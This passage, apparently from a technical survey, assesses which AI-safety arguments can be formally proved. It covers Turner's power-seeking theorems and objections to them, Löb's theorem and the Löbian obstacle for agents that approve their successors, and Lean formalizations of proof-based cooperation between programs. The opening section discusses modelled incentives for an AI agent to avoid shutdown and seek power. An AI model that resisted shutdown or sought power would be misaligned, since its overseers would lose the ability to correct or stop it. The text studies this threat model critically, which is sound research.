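Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and he holds that the theorems establish something weaker. He calls this pattern premise shifting. In his reading, Turner's results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and they don't show that agents would pursue anything strongly enough to disempower humanity.

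The mathematics supports him on the last point. The theorems compare how often one action is better than another, without measuring how much the agent would sacrifice for it. The robot's process contains no people to disempower. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers other agents, and they only conjecture that agents accumulate resources at others' expense. The dispute over whether the theorems concern power at all is partly about words, since some of them do concern POWER as the paper defines it.

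Another objection, designer neutrality, concerns the orbits themselves. Turner and colleagues assume almost nothing about who chooses the reward function, and prove that permuting a desirable one can produce many undesirable ones. Thorstad replies that the risk depends on which rewards designers are likely to choose. A company that wants parcels delivered to town A might misjudge the value of speed or safety, but it is unlikely to assign the value of a delivery to the off state by mistake. The figure of 18 in 24 is a probability only if all 24 assignments are equally likely. If 95% of designers' choices were among the 6 assignments that favour switching off, the robot would avoid shutdown at most 5% of the time, and the theorems would still be true.

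The paper partly anticipates this. It says in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely in practice than others, and in the discussion that designers try to specify good rewards. It replies that rewards without bad incentives may still be hard to specify. That may be true. For example, giving the off state the highest reward stops the robot from resisting shutdown, but also makes it switch itself off before delivering anything. But the claim that good rewards are hard to specify is an empirical one about designers and their tools, and Thorstad is right that it needs its own argument. He adds that weak assumptions may only ever yield weak conclusions. He cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that, if we assume little about designers, agents can be expected to preserve their options and current goals and to leave less to chance, but not much else.

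Thorstad also argues that simple reinforcement learning poorly represents agents clever enough to overpower humanity, that some modelled threats may have easy technical fixes, and that many models leave out moral understanding and motivation. The objection about morality seems weaker against the orbit theorems than against the conclusion people draw from them. The theorems' reward functions can include any moral concern that a state can represent, such as whether people are well. But a permutation can move the value of a good outcome to an arbitrary one, so the count again includes many goals that nobody would try to give a machine.

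None of the theorems covers trained neural networks directly. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods should be more retargetable, using the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards. Whatever the reward, DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, doesn't learn to leave the first room, so changing the reward can't redirect it to outcomes elsewhere. A method that explores well can be redirected. They speculate that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking systems for most reward settings. Making this a theorem would require a proof that a particular training process is retargetable towards outcomes that require power, and that its permitted rewards include enough of the necessary permutations. They also warn that reward updates a network during training and need not become the network's goal. By 2023 Turner regarded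 his exposition of the optimal-policy results as technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal.

### Verdict

The counting lemma is ready to check in both its single-permutation and n-permutation forms, provided that its statement requires permutations to stay within the permitted class. The theorems about optimal policies are also ready to check for finite, fully observed processes with exact symmetries, though they would take much more work. A formalizer should define the average-reward criterion and the limit γ → 1 separately, and state "most" with its strict inequalities.

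The claim that trained AI systems will seek power over people is not a theorem. Proving it would require a probability for each reward function, rather than a count of reward functions, as well as a model of what training produces and an account of how an agent's options affect everyone else's. Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

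## Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

The agents in the power-seeking theorems never change their decision rule. An AI system that can rewrite its own code or build a successor has to judge in advance whether the new version will choose well. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only on mathematical proofs. They found that such an agent can't give blanket approval to a successor that uses the same proof system. They called this the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic.

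Proof assistants have accepted Löb's theorem several times. The obstacle also depends on a particular model of an agent, which is easier to dispute.

### Provability as a sentence of arithmetic

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Its sentences are about numbers, but logicians can give every sentence and proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and "some number encodes a proof of φ" becomes a sentence of arithmetic, abbreviated □φ.

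For a formal system T, the notation T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ. This is a fact about T, stated from outside, whereas □φ is a sentence in T's own language that T may or may not prove. Three derivability conditions connect the two:

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because T can verify any particular proof by calculation. D2 states inside T that proofs of φ → ψ and φ combine into a proof of ψ. D3 restates D1 inside T and usually takes the most work to prove.

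The proof of Löb's theorem also needs self-reference, which the fixed-point theorem supplies. For any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has that property.

### Löb's theorem line by line

Löb's theorem says that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. In *Löb's Theorem* (2016), Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein introduce the idea with the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then Santa Claus exists". The proof uses a sentence ψ of the same form, which T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Such a ψ exists by the fixed-point theorem. If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T proves each of the following lines.

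| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | Choice of ψ |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | D1 applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | D2 and line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | D2 and line 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Line 6 and the assumption |
| 8 | ψ | Line 7 and the choice of ψ |
| 9 | □ψ | D1 applied to line 8 |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

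T therefore proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences φ that it also proves. Let φ be the false sentence 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ is equivalent to the statement that T has no proof of 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1, and this result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

D1 is the rule that if the system proves φ, it also proves □φ. It is easily misread as the sentence φ → □φ. A system that proved this sentence for every φ would prove that if it is consistent, it can prove its own consistency. But it can also prove Gödel's second theorem about itself, which states that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. It would therefore prove that it is inconsistent.

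The choice of formula for "provable" matters too. Bailitis recounts in a talk on formalizing the theorem that the original question was whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Georg Kreisel showed in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula, and Löb showed in 1955 that the answer is yes for a strong enough notion of provability. Under an alternative formula due to Barkley Rosser, φ is provable if some number encodes a proof of φ and no smaller number encodes a proof of its negation. If T is consistent, this formula is true of the same sentences as the standard one. Yet T can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense, so the formula must violate D2 or D3. A formal statement about self-trust has to specify the formula, since two formulas that are true of the same sentences can give opposite results.

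### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and must keep the town downstream dry. It can choose from 1,000 gate settings, and it uses setting a only after proving in T the sentence φₐ, "setting a keeps the town dry". It could hand over control to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T, but by its own rule it must first prove that the handover keeps the town dry.

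The program can prove from the successor's code that the successor will use setting a only if □φₐ is true. To conclude that the town stays dry, it must also prove □φₐ → φₐ for every setting the successor might use. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for settings that T already proves safe. The program could therefore approve the successor in this way only if all 1,000 settings were provably safe, in which case it wouldn't matter which one the successor chose.

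Suppose setting 713 floods the town and T proves this. If T is consistent, the successor will never use that setting, and a person who trusts T can see why. But the program can't prove it, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a proof that T never proves φ₇₁₃ would also show that T is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The same difficulty arises for a program that predicts its own later decisions.

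The obstacle concerns approving the successor's decisions in advance. If the successor sent back a proof for every decision, the program could check each proof and accept its conclusion, but it would then have to take part in every decision. There is also no obstacle if the program can verify the successor's conduct without relying on the successor's proofs. For example, if the successor's code blocks every setting above 500, and the program has already proved that all other settings are safe, ordinary software verification is enough.

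### Weaker forms of trust

One way around the obstacle is to use a descending chain of systems. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ consist of T₀ and the sentence "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. If PA proves only true sentences, so does every system in the chain, and each approval is justified. But after 100 replacements the agent is using T₀, and the chain has no weaker system for the next successor.

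Each successor can also prove less than the one before, and some theorems that it can still prove become far harder to prove. This follows from a result of Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski, which Saitou and Noguchi (2026) checked in Lean in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*. Suppose a system loses an axiom that its other axioms don't imply. Then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the weaker system still proves some theorem whose smallest proof has a code number greater than f(n), where n is the code number of the theorem's smallest proof in the original system.

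A second approach, parametric trust, avoids the loss of strength. It adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number and, for each formula φ, an axiom that if κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1). These axioms are true for every value of κ, by induction. They hold vacuously for κ = 0, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. The axioms are therefore true for κ = 1, so the theorems are too, and the same reasoning applies to each successive value.

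The dam program now uses a setting, or hands over control, only after proving that the town will stay dry for the next κ days. Suppose it hands over tomorrow to a successor that follows the same rule. If κ > 0, the new axioms imply that the town will stay dry for κ − 1 days after the handover. Together with a proof that the town will stay dry today, this covers all κ days. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. The program can therefore approve a successor exactly like itself.

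This works because the system never proves κ > 0. If it did, it would also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. The program therefore can't conclude from this guarantee that its successor will keep the town dry for even one day. People studying the system from outside can conclude this, because they know its theorems hold for every κ. In a LessWrong discussion, *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one reader suggests that some later agent will discover that κ has run out. The reply is that such agents never discover anything about κ and can always approve a successor.

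The method suits goals that have to hold at every step. In designs with stronger self-trust, a goal without a deadline can cause the procrastination paradox. For example, if the gates must open at some point and each agent trusts its successor to open them, every agent can leave the job to the next, and the gates never open.

### Incompleteness and Löb's theorem in proof assistants

Natarajan Shankar began the formal work on incompleteness in 1986. John Harrison used HOL Light to prove Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, that some sentence in a suitable system can be neither proved nor refuted. Russell O'Connor also formalized incompleteness, but his version assumes as axioms several facts that Gödel's second theorem needs. Lawrence Paulson proved both theorems in Isabelle, using a theory of hereditarily finite sets (sets built up from the empty set in finitely many steps) instead of arithmetic.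 Bailitis added Löb's theorem to Paulson's development and also formalized the theorem in Rocq.

The most complete version for arithmetic is in Foundation, a Lean library for mathematical logic by Shogo Saitou and Mashu Noguchi. As far as they know, nobody had previously formalized the incompleteness theorems entirely within arithmetic. The proofs of both theorems have been free of `sorry` since 4 September 2024 and contained no AI-generated code on that date.

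| Theorem | Assumptions about T | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First incompleteness | Extends R₀, is Δ₁-definable and Σ₁-sound | T neither proves nor refutes some sentence |
| Gödel–Rosser | Extends IΣ₁, is Δ₁-definable and consistent | T neither proves nor refutes some sentence |
| Second incompleteness | Extends IΣ₁, is Δ₁-definable and consistent | T does not prove its own consistency |
| Löb | Extends IΣ₁ and is Δ₁-definable | If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ |
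| Löb, inside arithmetic | Extends IΣ₁ and is Δ₁-definable | IΣ₁ ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ |

R₀ is a very weak theory of addition, multiplication and order. IΣ₁ allows induction only for properties of the form "some number passes this mechanical test". T is Δ₁-definable if, roughly, a program can decide which sentences are axioms of T. T is Σ₁-sound if, whenever T proves that some number passes a mechanical test, some number really does pass it.

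Saitou and Noguchi first prove Löb's theorem for any formula that satisfies D1 to D3 in a system with fixed points. This proof is little more than the ten lines above. Most of the work is in constructing a formula for provability and showing that it satisfies D1 to D3. To show that IΣ₁, a formal system defined in Lean, proves a sentence, they show that the sentence is true in every structure that satisfies IΣ₁. By the completeness theorem for first-order logic, IΣ₁ then proves the sentence. This avoids writing long proofs in IΣ₁ about another system defined inside it.

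They also prove in Lean that PA and IΣ₁ are Δ₁-definable and Σ₁-sound, so the theorems apply to both. One gap remains for systems whose axioms a program can list but not necessarily recognise. Saitou and Noguchi replace such a system with an equivalent one that has recognisable axioms, and prove that the original can't prove the consistency of the replacement. To show that the original can't prove its own consistency, they would also have to prove inside arithmetic that the two systems are equivalent.

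### Three versions in Agda

The paper by Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein is about small programming languages defined in the proof assistant Agda. In Agda, as in Lean, statements are types, and proofs are programs of those types. In the paper, □X is the type of code for programs of type X, so □X → X is the type of an interpreter, which takes code and runs it. If Löb's theorem holds for a language whose programs always finish, it implies that the language can't have an interpreter for itself.

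The shortest version takes 12 lines. It makes Löb's theorem a primitive rule of a tiny language and interprets that language in Agda, which shows that the rule is consistent if Agda is. The argument extends to richer languages whose rules Agda can interpret one at a time. As Gross and colleagues say, this shows that the theorem is safe to assume but doesn't derive it. They derive it in about a hundred lines by assuming that the language has a quine (a program that reproduces its own code), which serves as ψ. Another version assumes only that the language can quote its own code, but none of these theorems is about PA.

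Gross's repository, *lob*, records that he began the quine-based version with Fallenstein's help at a MIRI workshop in June 2015.

### Self-trust in a working proof assistant

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) tried to get a proof assistant to accept the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" for its own logic. They worked in HOL4, which is based on higher-order logic (HOL), and distinguished outer HOL, the logic that HOL4 runs on, from inner HOL, a description of that logic written inside HOL4.

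Ramana Kumar and others had already proved that everything provable in inner HOL is true in all its models, according to MIRI's announcement of the new paper. But a model interprets inner HOL's terms as sets, so a further step was needed to get from "the inner copy of φ is true in this model" to φ itself. Fallenstein and Kumar built a model in which inner terms have the same meaning as their outer counterparts. Their program goes through a term piece by piece and proves in HOL4 that the two meanings match. For "the successor of x", for example, it proves that the inner expression denotes the set that represents x + 1.

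HOL4 therefore accepts a separate theorem for each sentence φ that the program handles, rather than one theorem that everything HOL proves is true. Each theorem states that if inner HOL proves the copy of φ, then φ holds. The method does not cover sentences about the type of sets from which the model is built, or systems to which a user has added new axioms.

Each of these theorems also assumes that a very large type exists. Fallenstein and Kumar tried to make this assumption equivalent to the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. Inner HOL lacks this assumption, so it can't justify the same step again. The result therefore implements one step of a descending chain, in software that people use. Fallenstein and Kumar extended the method to model polymorphism, which assumes an infinite hierarchy of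 such cardinals, allows repeated reflection, and is meant for verifying systems that replace themselves.

The Foundation library also uses a stronger system to prove a weaker one consistent. Reservoir's *Foundation* page lists a proof that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent relative to Lean's type theory.

### Is the obstacle an artefact?

The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle comes from treating an agent's reasoning as pure symbol manipulation, when the truth of its conclusions depends on what the symbols refer to. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling can follow its logic perfectly and still be wrong about the game. According to the post, no agent can prove that its own reasoning is sound, and people manage without such a proof. The post proposes that an agent hold the soundness of its logic L as a belief outside L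 and revise that belief based on experience, which would let it accept a proof in L from anyone.

A critic in the comments replies that an agent with this belief is in effect using a stronger system, L′. The agent can approve a successor that uses only L, but not one that shares its belief. The post's author answers that the successor doesn't need the belief, because its proofs in L are enough. That works for one replacement, but the successor can't approve another agent like itself. The post's proposal amounts to the first step of a descending chain, so the critic seems to be right that it doesn't describe a new kind of agent.

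A better argument for the artefact view is that the obstacle depends on requiring proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call a property of an agent "tiling" if the agent preserves it over time. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he had no positive result about when such agents tile. Their paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. Such an agent could hand over the dam if it thought a flood sufficiently unlikely, without proving that T is sound. It would still need good reasons for its probabilities, which avoiding Löb's theorem doesn't provide.

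It may also be possible to keep part of the system fixed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about tiling research, accepts that the obstacle matters for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, but would prefer research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. The system could then become very capable without having to approve changes to that level. This would limit self-modification, but a guarantee may be easier to prove.

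### Verdict

Lean has checked Löb's theorem for systems of arithmetic that extend IΣ₁, and Isabelle has checked it for the theory of hereditarily finite sets. Setting φ to 0 = 1 in the theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind proves □φ → φ for every φ. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version for proofs of limited length, which matters for programs that decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs.

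As a claim about what AI systems can safely build, the Löbian obstacle is not a theorem, because it assumes that an agent acts only on proofs and bases its approval of a successor on trust in the successor's proof system. For an agent that meets both conditions, such as the dam program, the limit follows directly from Löb's theorem. The soundness argument for parametric trust seems ready to check in Foundation, though a formalizer would first have to define a system whose axioms refer to its own theorems.

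## Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem, which limits what an agent can prove about its successor, also lets two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where self-interested players are expected not to. Each of the two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Both score 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other scores 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so players who meet once and choose independently both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

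This changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If two people both submit it, neither gains by switching to another program, because switching lowers that person's payoff from 2 to at most 1. He called such a pair a program equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of code with a search for proofs.

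### Why two FairBots cooperate

FairBot cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first, which suggests that neither will find one. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

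Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA can prove from the source code that if a proof of φ exists, then FairBot cooperates with FairBot. This is written □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats this derivation and assumes at the last step that the formal system proves only true sentences. That step doesn't need the assumption, because FairBot cooperates whenever a proof exists, even if the system proves false sentences elsewhere. The assumption is needed to show that nobody can exploit FairBot. If PA could prove a false sentence about an opponent, FairBot might cooperate with a program that defects.

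### Calculating an outcome

FairBot's search never ends if there is no proof, so nobody can run it against every opponent, but its outcomes can still be calculated. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) credit Bárász and colleagues with a finite procedure for calculating the outcomes of modal agents, whose actions depend only on which sentences about the two players are provable.

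The procedure fills in a table of levels. At level 0, every claim of the form "PA proves φ" counts as true. At each later level, such a claim counts as true if φ holds at all lower levels. Level 0 represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and so proves everything, level 1 the case in which PA is consistent but proves that it isn't, and so on. PA can't rule these cases out, so they affect what it can prove. But if PA proves only true sentences, none of these cases holds, and the actual outcome is the one the table settles on.

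The outcome of a pairing always settles as the level increases. Once a provability claim counts as false, it stays false at every higher level, so each claim can change only once. If nothing changes from one level to the next, nothing changes afterwards. A pairing that involves two provability claims therefore settles by level 2.

One example is FairBot against CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), a program from the 2022 paper. In its unbounded form, CupodBot defects if PA proves that the opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates.

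| Level | PA proves that CupodBot cooperates | FairBot | PA proves that FairBot defects | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | C | Yes | D |
| 1 | No | D | No | C |
| 2 and above | No | D | No | C |

At level 0 both claims count as true, so FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. Each program's action at level 0 is the opposite of what the other needs to prove, so both claims are false from level 1 on. FairBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot gets 0 because PA can't prove that FairBot's search fails, even though the search does fail.

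### Proof search with a budget

Critch's FairBotₖ checks only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates, so it always stops. The notation □ₙφ stands for the arithmetical sentence that φ has a proof of at most n symbols. The ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't cover proofs with a length limit, because a proof may exist but exceed the limit.

The bounded theorem concerns a proof system S that extends arithmetic and can write a number k in about log k symbols. Let E(n) bound the length of a proof in S which verifies that a given n-symbol proof is correct. Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that eventually exceeds every constant multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c. Critch's theorem says:

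If S proves that, for every k, □ₙp(k) → p(k) with n = f(k), then there is a number K such that S proves p(k) for all k > K.

For FairBotₖ, p(k) is the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with itself" and f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the program cooperates, and S can prove this implication from the code. The theorem therefore implies that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate once k is large enough.

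The proof follows the ten lines of Löb's argument and counts symbols. Choose a function g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Let ψ(k) be a sentence that S proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Suppose ψ(k) does have such a proof. S can then reason as follows:

- Adding a few lines to the proof of ψ(k) gives a proof of "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Its length is g(k) plus a multiple of log k.
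- Verifying the original proof of ψ(k) gives a proof that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. This takes at most E(g(k)) symbols.
- Together they give a proof of p(k), and for large k its length is below f(k).
- By the theorem's hypothesis, p(k) is true.

S has now proved ψ(k) for all large k in a single proof. Applying this proof to a particular k mainly requires writing out the digits of k. A budget of a trillion symbols, for example, takes only 13 digits to write. So for large k, ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows.

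With the bounded theorem, programs that always finish can cooperate by proof. Critch also extends the result to programs with different code. An agent is G-fair if S proves that the agent cooperates whenever a proof of the opponent's cooperation fits within the agent's budget. This budget grows with the length of the opponent's code according to a function G. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both their budgets exceed some threshold, even if they are written in different programming languages.

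Critch and colleagues also apply the theorem to mutual defection and conclude that two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other. The theorem applies because a proof that both defect would make both defect. They defect even though CupodBot seems more generous than FairBot, since it cooperates when it finds no proof that its opponent defects.

### Does the bounded theorem stand?

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, grants that the theorem may be true and its proof correct, but doubts that it applies to real programs. PA has nonstandard models, structures that satisfy its axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. An agent that reasons in PA can't rule out that it is working in one of them. Stevens argues that the threshold K might then be one of the extra numbers, so FairBotₖ would cooperate only with budgets no computer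 could reach.

The objection seems mistaken. By the theorem, S proves a certain sentence that contains an ordinary number K written out in digits, so K is finite. FairBotₖ goes through finite strings one at a time rather than working inside a model, and the theorem determines what it will find. However, Critch's proof gives no value for K, which may be far too large to be useful.

One open problem in Levine's survey of September 2026 is to find an explicit threshold for FairBotₖ in a specific proof system. Mathematicians would first have to establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, and then use "the repaired cooperation argument". Levine doesn't say there what was repaired. He doesn't claim that the theorem is false, and he presents cooperation between FairBots as a known result.

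"Internal domination" presumably means that S must prove that f grows fast enough. Critch's proof uses the growth condition inside S, but the theorem as printed in 2016 requires only that the condition be true. An example shows that truth isn't enough. Let f(k) be 0 if some number below k encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in S, and k otherwise. If S is consistent, f(k) always equals k, which grows fast enough when E is, say, a polynomial. Let p(k) say that no number below k encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in S. S can prove the theorem's hypothesis for this p and f, because either p(k) is true or f(k) = 0, and no proof has zero symbols. The theorem would then imply that S proves that p(k) holds for all large k. S would therefore prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

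The theorem therefore needs the extra hypothesis that S proves the growth condition. S can prove it easily when f(k) = k and E has a known polynomial bound, so two FairBots still cooperate.

The proof of the theorem about G-fair agents also has a gap. It goes from "S proves that a general statement has a short proof" to "S proves that each instance has a short proof". Critch establishes this step as a rule for statements that S has already proved, but applies it to a statement that S has only assumed. Proving the corresponding implication inside S should fix this, and may be the repair that Levine mentions.

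The 2022 restatement requires f(k) to exceed c log k for some positive constant c, but it should require this for every positive c. Suppose f(k) is half the number of binary digits in k, and p(k) is the false claim that k is less than 0. Every proof of p(k) must include the digits of k, so none has at most f(k) symbols. The theorem's hypothesis then holds vacuously, and the theorem would imply that S proves a falsehood. The paper applies the theorem only with f(k) equal to k or about k/2, so its results about particular programs aren't affected.

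### The Lean formalization

An ICML 2026 workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, describes a Lean library with nine programs. People wrote proofs of the outcomes of all 45 matches between them, including each program's match against itself. An automated system that turns descriptions of strategies into Lean theorems then proved 40 of the outcomes again without help.

The workshop paper claims the first Lean 4 formalization of proof-based games between programs. The later paper by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, claims only the first such formalization with limits on proof length. It credits ModalAgents, a 2026 Lean library by A. M. Berns, with formalizing the modal agents of Bárász and colleagues. That library uses unbounded provability, so it doesn't represent proof lengths.

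Critch and colleagues listed properties the proof system should have but did not choose a particular system. Duclaux and colleagues specify one, also called S, which is PA with two extra constants for the actions C and D and an axiom about them. They measure a proof's length in symbols, counting all the formulas in each step. The Lean code builds on the Foundation library, contains no `sorry`, and adds no axioms to Lean's standard three.

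AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, which has about 159,000 lines. A reader who trusts Lean and Foundation needs to examine ten definitions to judge what the theorems mean. These definitions cover the language and axioms, proof length, bounded provability, the encoding and naming of programs and formulas, the sentences that programs search for, and the evaluator that determines what a program plays. Examining them is much less work than reading the proofs, but it isn't trivial, because a mistake in how a program is named inside a sentence could change the meaning of every outcome theorem.

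The largest part of the work, about 96,000 lines, proves that S can verify its own proofs using a bounded number of symbols. Critch and colleagues assumed that this number is proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. They prove it inside S, which gives their system the kind of internal fact that the printed theorem had left out. They then prove the bounded version of Löb's theorem for f(k) = k and use it to show that two copies of FairBotₖ, which they call DupocBot, cooperate for all sufficiently large k.

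The weaker bound is enough because the argument verifies only very short proofs, whose length is at most some power of log k. But it is unlikely to give a practical threshold, since even (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k passes about 3 × 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, and finding it is part of Levine's open problem on quantitative bounded Löb. The general problem is to bound the length of the shortest proof of a sentence P, given that S has a k-symbol proof of □P → P. Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants, and suggests starting with a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest budgets at which two given programs cooperate. The degree-16 result makes some polynomial bound for S look likely, because the step of Löb's argument in which S verifies an earlier proof is the one that adds the most length.

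### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot and CupodBot meet with large budgets, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, as their unbounded versions do. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests a proof by symmetry. If exchanging C and D turns one program into the other, they should play opposite actions. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent does, so it must be the one that defects.

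The 2022 paper explains why this argument fails as it stands. Exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them in the proof system. For example, if C is encoded as 0 and D as 1, a proof that a program outputs 0 may be shorter than the mirror-image proof that another program outputs 1. One search could then succeed within a limited budget while the other fails.

Duclaux and colleagues remove this obstacle through their choice of S. Its extra axiom is that one action constant equals 0 and the other equals 1, in either order. S also includes the same axiom with the constants exchanged. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

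Sentences about programs need the same treatment. A program's code number already reflects the actions in its code, so exchanging the two action constants in a sentence doesn't change the number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to DupocBot and CupodBot by the same number, combined with the two action constants in a different order for each program. Exchanging the constants then turns each program's name into the other's.

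With these definitions, the symmetry argument proves the conjectured outcome for S at every budget k. Critch and colleagues stated the conjecture for any proof system with the properties they list, and the argument may still fail in a system that treats the two actions differently.

The formalization also corrected a published example. DIMCID, another program from the 2022 paper, searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. Critch and colleagues rated its match against a program that always cooperates as easy, and answered that both cooperate. But a short proof that DIMCID defects would also establish the implication, whatever the opponent does, because "I cooperate" would be false. DIMCID would then find a proof of the implication and defect. A proof of its defection is therefore self-fulfilling, like a proof of FairBot's cooperation, and the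 bounded theorem shows that such a proof exists when the budget k is large enough. DIMCID then defects against every program. DupocBot and DIMCID therefore defect against each other, which settles a match that the 2022 paper had listed as an open problem.

### Nine outcomes and one question about proof length

Twelve programs in the later library form 78 pairs. Lean has accepted a proof of the outcome for 69 of these pairs. For the other nine, it has accepted a theorem that gives the outcome both if a certain true sentence has a proof within the budget and if it doesn't.

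CupodTrollBot, one of the programs behind this difficulty, searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. No such proof exists for DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates with it at every budget. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates. That proof has to show that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of up to k symbols failed. If it fits within the budget, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets a payoff of 3.

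When a search for a proof fails, the failure can't always be proved within the same length limit. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof in S, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects, but S has no proof of this within k symbols.

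For the nine open pairs, the problem leads back to the consistency of S. Let Con(n) be the sentence that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S proves Con(n) for each particular n, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. A proof that checks them one by one would be extremely long, and nobody knows how much shorter a proof could be. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of Con(n) in S needs at least nᵋ symbols for some ε > 0. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result on whether about n symbols would be enough.

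They prove that if DupocBot finds the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot, then S has a proof of Con(n) with only slightly more than k symbols, for some n slightly below k. So if such short consistency proofs don't exist for large k, DupocBot defects. If they do exist, DupocBot's choice is still not determined, because the proof it needs must fit within k symbols.

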